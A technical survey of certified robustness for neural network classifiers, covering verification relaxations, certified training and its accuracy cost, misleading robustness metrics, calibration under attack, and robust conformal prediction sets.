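A network can withstand strong attacks and still be almost impossible to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. Their best adversarially trained network classified 72.4 per cent of test images correctly under a strong attack. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image proved none of the first ten robust, and Mao and colleagues record the network's certified robustness as about zero. Ten images are a small sample (if a quarter of all images were provable, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in eighteen), but the gap between tested and proved robustness is clearly very large. Training can close most of this gap, but doing so lowers accuracy.

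### What a verifier has to compute

A network assigns a score to each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust at an image if the margin stays positive throughout the ball around it, so verifying robustness means checking that the smallest margin in the ball is positive.

Most networks in this literature use units that compute relu(z) = max(z, 0). Within a given ball, such a unit is always active (it outputs z), always inactive (it outputs 0), or unstable (it switches between the two). If no unit is unstable, the network is linear on the ball and the smallest margin is easy to find. With k unstable units, the network can have up to 2ᵏ linear pieces, or about 10¹⁵ when k = 50. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects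 a method that is fast on every network.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A relaxation is much faster but over-estimates the set of possible outputs, so a positive margin in the over-estimate proves that the network is robust, while a negative one leaves the question open. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how branch and bound makes a relaxation complete. If the relaxation fails on the whole ball, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the ball into one part where the unit is active and another where it is inactive. The unit is exactly linear in each part, so the bounds usually tighten. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. In practice it also stops at a time limit, so even a complete verifier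 can leave some images undecided.

The choice of verification method can change the result a great deal. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists two published figures for the certified robustness of one training recipe on CIFAR-10 at 2 steps: 51 per cent with a relaxation alone and 63 per cent with complete verification. At 8 steps the figures were 34.6 and 35.4 per cent, so the extra computation gained little. Complete verification is also slow. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify the candidate networks from a single training method at 2 steps. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were on the Pareto front. Formal explanations multiply the computation, because each one can take many calls to a verifier.

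When a yes-or-no proof fails, a partial result may still be useful. PREMAP2, a tool built by Björklund and colleagues, finds a set of inputs on which the network provably meets the specification and estimates what share of the region the set covers. If a sticker hides part of a traffic sign, for example, the tool can prove that the prediction is correct for a large share of possible sticker patterns, even if the network misclassifies the sign with others. This share is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker, who would choose one of the remaining patterns. It is more informative about accidental damage, provided the assumed distribution of patterns is realistic.

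### A difference that is always zero

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which records only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. It cannot prove that x − x is constant, and it fails on a very small network for the same reason. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units both compute relu(x), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. IBP bounds each unit between 0 and 1, but it can only bound the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

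Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.6 plus this difference. The true margin is 0.6 everywhere, so the classifier is robust. IBP cannot prove this, because its bounds on the margin, −0.4 and 1.6, allow negative values.

DeepZ, a tighter relaxation, bounds each unit by linear functions of its input. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. When DeepZ subtracts one unit from the other, the x/2 terms cancel, and the difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The margin is then at least 0.1, which is enough for a proof. CROWN, another linear relaxation, uses the same upper line but takes either 0 or x as the lower one. On this network it bounds the difference only by [−1, 1], no better than IBP, although it proves more than DeepZ on many larger networks. Branch and bound splits the input range at x = 0. Both units are 0 on one side and equal x on the other, so a verifier that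 keeps these formulas computes a difference of exactly 0.

The failure comes from how IBP treats weights. If the inputs to a layer can each vary by r around their central values, and the layer has weight matrix W, the outputs can vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The bound therefore adds up contributions that would cancel in the network, and the error tends to grow from layer to layer. IBP can be exact when there is nothing to cancel. For example, it gives the true range, from 0 to 2, for the network 2 − relu(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1.

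### Training a network to suit the verifier

Certified training uses such bounds in the loss. For each training image, the algorithm propagates the whole ball through the network to get a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score, then computes the usual loss from these bounds. This loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because it uses the loss at one perturbed image found by an attack, and another image in the ball may have a higher loss.

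Including IBP bounds in the loss penalizes cancellation. If both units in the example are multiplied by a positive weight a before subtraction, the output is still always 0, but the interval becomes [−a, a], so training shrinks a towards zero. This is harmless there because the two units contributed nothing, but useful functions often need cancellation. For example, relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 5, with perturbations of up to 0.5, the true output is exactly 1, but IBP subtracts [3.5, 4.5] from [4.5, 5.5] and gets [0, 2].

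The same function can be written as relu(1 − relu(1 − x)). At x = 5 the inner unit is inactive throughout the ball, and IBP gives exactly 1. This network is easier to verify than the first, but it needs an extra layer, and it is flat beyond x = 1 because a unit has switched off. IBP training is similarly known to deactivate units, and Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable units in a digit classifier trained with IBP as in one trained with the best adversarial method.

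Some functions cannot be represented by any network that IBP can analyze precisely. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no ReLU network can classify certain sets of three points on a line in a way that IBP can completely verify. One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function when no proof is required, but networks with one hidden layer fail on some simple datasets even under a weaker verification requirement. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to tighter relaxations, which can exactly handle a larger class of functions of one variable. With several variables, even the tightest relaxation that treats each unit separately cannot be exact for the class of convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions, which includes the maximum of two numbers.

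These theorems do not rule out proving that a useful image classifier is robust, because they concern exact or complete analysis, while a robustness proof needs only a positive margin. Baader and other colleagues had proved in 2020 that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. That theorem allows a small error and sets no limit on network size, so it is compatible with the negative results. Certified training is therefore most restrictive for networks of practical size.

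Recent methods apply the restriction more lightly. MTL-IBP, one of the most successful, minimises

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss,

and leaves the proof to a complete verifier after training. SABR, another, propagates only a small box around a harmful perturbation instead of the whole ball. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α in a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified robustness rose too at first, because a less restricted network is right more often, and then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

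### Why looser bounds train better networks

Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, even though looser bounds may restrict the network needlessly. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, using each for both training and the final proof. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images it certified against perturbation size, and took the area under the curve.

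| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified robustness after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

hBox uses intervals for unstable units and exact formulas for the rest, and CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals everywhere except in the final bound. The pattern was not peculiar to this network. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, IBP came first in five and lost the other to CROWN-IBP (R) by less than a point.

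A theorem by Jovanović and colleagues rules out the explanation that tight bounds are bad in themselves. Let CR(θ, r) be the certified robustness of a network with weights θ under relaxation r, for a fixed perturbation size. If r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, then

max CR(θ, r₁) ≥ max CR(θ, r₂),

where each maximum runs over all possible weights. To see why, take the weights that are best for r₂. Every image that r₂ certifies with these weights, r₁ certifies as well, so r₁ does at least as well on the same network, and its own best weights can only improve on that. An optimiser that always found the best weights would therefore never lose by using the tighter relaxation. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave 83.7 per cent against 86.8. A network at least as good as the IBP one existed, and gradient descent did not find it.

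Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the training loss. One is continuity, whether the bounds change gradually when the weights do. Their example is the difference of two equal units from above, but each unit now computes relu(x + w), with w trainable. While w is between −1 and 1, both units are unstable and hBox's lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). At w = 1 both units become active for every input, hBox switches to the exact formulas, and the bound jumps from almost −2 to the true value, 0. At w = 0.9 an optimiser is close to the weight that gives the exact bound, but the slope leads it away, down to w = −1, where the bound is also 0 because both units are off for every input. CROWN's bounds also jump, because it switches between two lower lines. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

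The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and examined how the output bounds depend on δ. For IBP and hBox, the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use lines whose slopes are ratios of earlier bounds, so each layer produces ratios of more complicated polynomials. With B further blocks of layers after the first, each M units wide, the degree of these polynomials can reach 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹. For two hidden layers of 100 units (B = 1), that is 60,000. This is an upper limit, but functions of this kind can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

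Only IBP is both continuous and insensitive, which fits the table. Five relaxations on small networks would be weak evidence by themselves. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately altered the properties. They loosened IBP in two ways, one smooth and one with many jumps, and designed the version with jumps to have strictly tighter bounds. At one setting, the smooth version gave 80.0 per cent certified robustness and the version with jumps gave 57.0 per cent, averaged over four runs. Looseness also reduced certified robustness, since a barely loosened IBP gave 85.4 per cent. When they tried to repair existing relaxations, changes that improved one property often damaged another, and no modified relaxation beat plain IBP.

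The paradox therefore arises in training, and better optimisation can reduce it. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that training with tight relaxations improves when the loss is smoothed with random Gaussian noise, because the noise turns jumps in the loss into slopes. Mao and colleagues still considered intervals most effective for training in 2025.

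### What provability costs in accuracy

*CTBENCH* retrained the main methods with one code base, one network architecture and systematic tuning. In the table, the adversarial columns show results for EDAC, the strongest adversarial method compared, and the certified columns show results for whichever method had the highest certified robustness. All figures are percentages.

| Images and largest change | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: under attack | Certified: accuracy | Certified: under attack | Certified: proved |
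|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 of the range | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 of the range | 99.5 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | 91.3 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 91.3 | 79.0 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 27.7 |

On digits, robustness can be proved with almost no loss of performance. On CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, the certified network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs, and its accuracy under attack is 6.5 points lower than the uncertified network's. However, its tested and proved robustness are almost equal, with only 0.6 per cent of the images classified correctly under attack but lacking a proof.

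Results from 2026 improve on these figures modestly. On CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues reached 65.1 per cent certified robustness and 79.2 per cent ordinary accuracy at 2 steps, and 35.8 per cent certified robustness and 53.7 per cent ordinary accuracy at 8 steps. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues achieved the best figures, 30.7 per cent certified robustness and 39.8 per cent ordinary accuracy, only by tuning MTL-IBP more thoroughly. The newer method from Melis and colleagues reached 28.2 per cent certified robustness on the same dataset.

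Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single networks is misleading, because every method has settings that trade accuracy for provability. They searched for the whole Pareto front of each method and found that most published results fell short of it. One of their SABR networks, for example, has 82.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 64.1 per cent certified robustness at 2 steps. No network in *CTBENCH* would have met a specification requiring 80 per cent accuracy and 64 per cent certified robustness, but better tuning of an existing method was enough to meet it.

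There has been little progress at 8 steps. A 2021 version of IBP training already reached 35.0 per cent certified robustness, less than a percentage point below the 2026 result, and Kaulen and colleagues found that both old and new methods contribute to the front. SortNet, a different architecture whose design guarantees that its outputs never change by more than its input does, reaches a higher 40.4 per cent certified robustness, with 54.8 per cent ordinary accuracy. However, it is well behind the best ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 2 steps and on Tiny ImageNet.

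Most of these numbers are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same images they use for the final evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning. At 2 steps, every front from the separate images was worse throughout. An applicant who copies a published recipe will probably get somewhat lower figures on new data.

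Melis and colleagues provide a fairly direct comparison of the accuracy lost to robustness itself and the accuracy lost to provability. They trained a teacher network adversarially, then a student with the same architecture. The student's loss function rewarded it for matching the teacher's label probabilities even on attacked images, and included an IBP term to make the student easier to verify. At 2 steps, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.7 per cent for the teacher to 79.2 for the student, and accuracy under attack fell from 72.4 to 68.4, while certified robustness rose from about zero to 65.1 per cent. The general theorems on robustness and accuracy do not readily explain the drop in accuracy, since the teacher was better both with and without an attack, though a stronger attack might narrow the difference. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which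 also trains students from adversarially trained teachers, likewise concludes that the best certifiable networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than networks tested only by attack.

Certified training does not always weaken a network against attacks. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the student of Melis and colleagues withstood slightly more attacks than its teacher, 94.6 per cent against 93.8. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned certified training for accuracy under attack instead of for proofs. Single-step adversarial training, which computes each harmful image in one step, can produce a network that suddenly loses almost all resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step one. Adding IBP-based terms to the loss prevented this collapse. On CIFAR-10 with changes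 of up to 24 steps, the combination beat adversarial training with a five-step attack and took less time. On shallower networks and at large perturbations, IBP training alone beat a ten-step method. De Palma and colleagues also show that tuning the same losses for tight bounds can greatly reduce accuracy under attack. Simpler behaviour within the ball seems to help against attacks up to a point, and training a network to be provable often goes past that point.

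### Scores that can rise without a safer model

Randomised smoothing also produces certificates, with a radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies of the image that get the winning label. Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean of R over the test set, with R counted as 0 for misclassified images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can have a high average certified radius.

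Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. Classifier A is right on every image, with p = 0.9. Classifier B gives every image the same label, so it is right on half of them, with p = 1. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, A's average radius is just under 1.28. B's radius on the images it gets right is about 3.8, the limit for that many copies, so its average is about 1.9. B therefore has the higher average radius, although at a radius of 1 A's certified robustness is 100 per cent and B's is 50 per cent. B's average would grow without limit as the number of copies increased. The ranking can also change with the number of copies. Sun and colleagues calculate that B leads with 50 copies, A with 100, and B again with 200.

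This happens because Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 on a hard image adds nothing. Researchers who choose training methods by average radius will therefore tend to favour methods that neglect hard images. Sun and colleagues found this in the leading methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. These methods had a higher average radius than simple training on noisy images but were right on fewer images overall. In their survey, ten papers claimed the best results with a customised model, and seven of them based the claim on average radius alone.

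To confirm the mechanism, Sun and colleagues trained a network to exploit it. They discarded hard images partway through training, showed the network images with large radii more often, and pushed p closer to 1 on the easy ones. The network reached the highest average radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. They propose publishing the whole distribution of p across the test set instead of the average radius. For a fixed σ and sampling budget, this distribution determines the share of images a classifier certifies at every radius, so readers can see whether a classifier has improved on easy images while getting worse on hard ones.

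Certified robustness at a fixed ε is harder to inflate, because each image counts once, however large its margin. Classifier B could never score above the share of images in its one class. But the figure depends on the verifier and does not show which images fail. Mao and colleagues compared six certified digit classifiers at a change of 0.3 and found that the verifier could not certify 452 of 10,000 images for any of them. If failures were independent across classifiers, we would expect almost no such images. In a landing system, the equivalent images might mostly show hazy or distant runways, so an assessor should ask for certified robustness by operating condition as well as overall.

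Higher certified robustness does not predict performance under other disturbances. Mao and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some kinds and greatly reduced it on others, and both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. The ranking by certified robustness was not strongly related to the ranking on corrupted images.

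## Robustness and uncertainty estimates

Most robustness certificates cover only a network's predicted label, so an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to change the network's confidence. This matters wherever a system acts on the confidence, for example by passing doubtful scans to a radiologist.

Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error and the Brier score. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a network reports 80 per cent confidence on each of ten images and is right on eight. Its expected calibration error is zero,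 and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Lower is better for both, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

### Adversarial training lowers confidence

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The ordinary networks had high confidence whether their predictions were right or wrong, while the robust networks had consistently lower confidence on the images they got wrong. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. Under a strong gradient-based attack, the figures were 0.27 and 0.68.

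Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, report that adversarially trained networks were less well calibrated than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 3.1 per cent for the ordinary network and 20.7 per cent for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.7 and 9.0 per cent.

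Part of the disagreement probably comes from how calibration is measured. An ordinary network is right on more than 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and usually reports high confidence, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy cannot be close to 0.67. Grabinski and colleagues' definition covers a family of measures, from the average gap to the largest gap at any confidence level, and 0.67 would be plausible for the largest. They also write that robust networks are "not always better calibrated", especially on clean data.

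Emde and colleagues ran attacks that change a network's confidence but not its predicted label. When these attacks raised adversarially trained networks' confidence in their predictions, the calibration error fell from 20.7 to 11.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 0.9 per cent on ImageNet. These networks must therefore have been under-confident on unaltered images. A likely reason is that adversarial training fits the confidence to attacked images, on which the network is often wrong. The network is right much more often on unaltered images, but its confidence does not rise enough to match.

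Developers usually correct this kind of bias with temperature scaling, which divides the network's score for every label by a constant T, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities. A T below 1 raises the confidence and a T above 1 lowers it, without changing the ranking of the labels or the prediction. But one temperature may not suit both ordinary and attacked images. If a network is right on 80 per cent of ordinary images and 42 per cent of attacked ones, a temperature that makes it well calibrated on ordinary images will probably leave it over-confident on attacked ones.

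### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Extreme confidence can also make a fragile model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed this with text classifiers, mainly using one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker replaces words one by one and keeps the replacements that lower the classifier's confidence most. If the classifier is almost 100 per cent confident whatever the text, the attacker learns very little from each attempt.

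Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of an ordinary classifier until its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.98 per cent. This did not change the label it gave to any text, but its accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 20 to 59 per cent. They then let the attacker undo the change on a copy of the classifier by choosing a new temperature using some labelled reviews. The attacker searched for texts that the copy misclassified and fed them to the original classifier, whose accuracy fell back to 20 per cent.

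The same thing can happen by accident. One adversarial training method rescales the gradients during training, which makes the finished classifier extremely over-confident. Its accuracy under attack appeared to be 61 per cent but fell to 23 per cent when the attacker recalibrated it, which is only slightly better than having no defence. Extreme under-confidence also hindered some attacks, though much less.

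Grabinski and colleagues counted a network as robust only if it did well under AutoAttack, a demanding collection of attacks. Their networks were truly robust, and they were also less confident. Raina and colleagues changed only the confidence, which cannot make labels harder to change but does hide harmful inputs from the attack's search. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither high nor low confidence is evidence of robustness. Anyone who tests robustness by attack should first let the attacker adjust the temperature, the positive number that divides all the scores. A formal verifier avoids the problem because this division does not change which score is highest.

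Applying temperature during training can also produce a genuine gain in robustness. With T = 200, the classifier's scores must be much further apart to fit the training data. After recalibration, its accuracy under the same attack was 31 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a classifier trained at the usual temperature. Its ordinary accuracy fell by one point.

### Worst-case bounds on calibration

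An attacker who cannot change a model's labels can still severely distort its calibration. With changes of at most 2 steps per pixel, Emde and colleagues raised the calibration error of an ordinary ImageNet network from 3.7 to 47.2 per cent without changing any predictions. The worst of the same attacks raised the adversarially trained network's error from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent. Emde and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to estimate borrowers' risk of default. Distorted confidences could lead the bank to underprice loans. If the bank monitors calibration and withdraws the model when its calibration looks wrong, an attacker could also force the model out of service by distorting its confidences.

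To bound the damage, Emde and colleagues start from two certificates for each image. One is the usual robustness certificate, with a Euclidean radius R. The other guarantees that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u throughout the same ball. Randomised smoothing can supply both. The worst case for the Brier score then follows directly, since the attacker does most harm by lowering the confidence of every correct prediction to l and raising that of every wrong one to u:

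worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones.

In the example of ten images, suppose the attacker can move each confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst Brier score is then 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234, up from 0.16.

The calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin. The Brier score is worst when the eight correct predictions have confidence 0.7 and the two wrong ones have 0.9. If both values fall into the same bin, the mean confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the calibration error is 0.06. Raising all ten confidences to 0.9 would give a larger error of 0.10. If 0.7 and 0.9 fall into different bins, the first assignment gives an error of 0.42.

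Finding the worst case therefore means choosing a bin and a confidence for every image at once. Emde and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem and solved it approximately. Their solver found errors up to 0.2 higher than a simpler gradient search did. A better solver might find still higher errors, so the result is an estimate of the worst case, whereas the Brier bound is exact for the given limits.

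The table shows results for smoothed CIFAR-10 networks whose certified robustness was within three points of the best at each radius. "Calibration training" means further training on images perturbed to harm calibration, and the columns give the better of two versions. All figures except the radius are percentages, with the Brier score multiplied by 100.

| Radius | Certified robustness | Worst calibration error, adversarial training | Worst calibration error, calibration training | Worst Brier score, adversarial training | Worst Brier score, calibration training |
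|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.8 | 27.1 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.3 | 41.3 | 28.9 | 19.4 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 24.9 |

Calibration training helped at the larger radii with little or no loss of certified robustness, so there need not be a trade-off between the two here, though the gains on ImageNet were only 1 to 2 per cent. A worst-case error of 41 points is still too large for the confidence to be much use in a safety argument. The bounds also cover only images whose labels are certified at the same radius, which at radius 1 excludes many images, presumably the hardest ones.

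### A separate bound for each range of confidence

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method for medical image classifiers that needs neither smoothing nor retraining. It bounds the miscalibration within one confidence bin by adding three terms:

gap on unaltered images + sampling error + L · R.

L is the highest rate at which the confidence changes with the input for any image in the bin, and R is the radius of the perturbation. With m images in the bin, the sampling error at 95 per cent confidence is √(ln 40 / 2m). If a bin holds 100 images and has a gap of 0.03, with L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.14 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22. Most of this is sampling error, which is large because the bin holds few images. The method leaves out images near the edge of a bin because a perturbation might move them into the next one.

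Fillioux and colleagues tested the bounds on 11 medical datasets with four networks, using random noise and four kinds of attack, all at R = 0.1. On data similar to the calibration data, the bounds held in at least 90 per cent of bins. The bounds from two simpler methods, which use the miscalibration measured on perturbed images as the bound, held in less than half of bins. But CalCErt's bounds were loose. For the two smaller transformer networks, they differed from the measured miscalibration by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. On organ scans that differed from the calibration data, CalCErt's bounds for one network held in only 23 to 57 per cent of bins.

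The derivation also has two weak steps. L comes from the slope of the confidence at the image, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the ball, and Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. More seriously, the sampling term allows for chance error in the measured accuracy, but an attack can also lower the accuracy by flipping labels, and the bound has no term for that. CalCErt therefore gives an empirically tested estimate, not a certificate in the strict sense.

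### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction usually builds its sets of labels in four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model finds its true label implausible. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 999 examples and a target coverage of 90 per cent, this is the 900th smallest.
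4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and put those with scores of at most τ in the set.

The guarantee assumes only that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The score of the new example's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets are then large.

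An attack breaks the assumption. Suppose τ = 0.90, so that the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.30 for a photograph of a truck, the set includes the true label. If a small perturbation reduces that probability to 0.05, the label drops out. An attacker who does this to every image can destroy the coverage. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), the coverage of an unprotected CIFAR-10 model fell to nearly zero under very small perturbations.

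An attacker can also do harm while leaving the true label in the prediction set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that make the sets as large as possible, which a test that measures only coverage would not detect.

### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues proposed a repair in 2021 that combines conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. It averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length ε can raise an average score of s to at most

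Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ),

with Φ as in the formula for the certified radius. The repair applies the same formula to the threshold. With τ = 0.90 and a perturbation of half the noise level, the new threshold is Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 0.96. If the true label scored at most 0.90 before the attack, it scores at most 0.96 afterwards and stays in the set. Coverage under attack is therefore at least as high as the original target.

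Suppose the averaged probabilities for an image are 0.80 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog", 0.05 for "fox" and 0.03 for "deer". At the old threshold, the set contains "cat" and "dog". The new threshold admits any label with a probability of at least about 0.04, so the set also includes "fox". The procedure cannot detect whether an image has been attacked, so it includes "fox" either way. On unattacked images, the sets are therefore larger than necessary and coverage exceeds the target.

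Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in the original guarantee. It assumes exact averages, but in practice one has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. Bounding the error for every held-out example does not work well. With 10,000 examples and 99.9 per cent confidence in each bound, the probability that all the bounds hold could be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. Yan and colleagues instead use the estimated average itself as the score. The held-out scores then contain the same kind of random error as a new one, and the procedure has to allow for sampling error only on the new input. A label with estimated score ŝ enters the set if

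ŝ − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ),

where b is the allowance for error. It equals √(ln(1/β) / 2N) for N noisy copies and an error probability β.

The correction can force the prediction set to include every label. With the 256 copies and β = 0.001 that Yan and colleagues used, b is about 0.12. The left-hand side can then never exceed 0.88, since no score is above 1. With ε/σ = 0.5, as in their experiments, the right-hand side already reaches 0.88 when τ is about 0.64. Any higher threshold admits every label for every image. This happened to the corrected baseline, which returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with more classes) and all 1,000 on ImageNet. Such a set has perfect coverage but, in the words of *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), "conveys no information".

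### Making robust sets smaller

Raising the threshold adds the most labels to the prediction sets when many scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues therefore transform the scores before smoothing them. They replace each score with its rank among 500 further held-out scores, then apply a steep S-shaped curve that spreads out the scores near the threshold. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so ordinary conformal sets would not change, but raising the threshold adds fewer labels. They also tried simulating the whole procedure during training, with a penalty for large sets. The table gives the smallest average sets they obtained at 90 per cent coverage.

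| Images | Perturbation length | Corrected baseline | Improved version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.36 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 100 | 18.3 | 5.46 times |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1,000 | 59.1 | 16.9 times |

Training contributed only to the CIFAR-100 result, while the ImageNet result also needed a tighter formula for the sampling error. The reductions look impressive partly because the baseline was useless, and a set of 59 labels is still too large for most purposes. Using more noisy copies also makes the sets smaller. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average set from 2.29 to 1.82 labels but required sixteen times the computation.

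*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) obtains smaller sets from a tighter bound. The bound uses the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies, which restricts what an attacker can achieve, while the earlier methods use only the average score. An alternative version does all the certification in advance on the held-out examples, which avoids computing a bound for every label of every new image.

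Zargarbashi and Bojchevski simplified the procedure further in 2025. Their method counts the share of noisy copies in which a label's probability reaches a set cut-off. Suppose a label normally needs a share of 60 per cent to enter the set. A perturbation of half the noise level cannot reduce that share below Φ(0.25 − 0.5), or about 40 per cent, so the robust procedure accepts any label with at least 40 per cent. The same calculation applies to every image. Because each copy gives only a yes or a no, a good estimate needs fewer copies. The method uses about 150 per image, where earlier ones commonly used around 10,000, although the direct comparison on CIFAR-10 was with 2,000. On ImageNet at 90 per cent coverage, the 2024 method returned every label once it allowed for sampling error, even with 2,000 copies.

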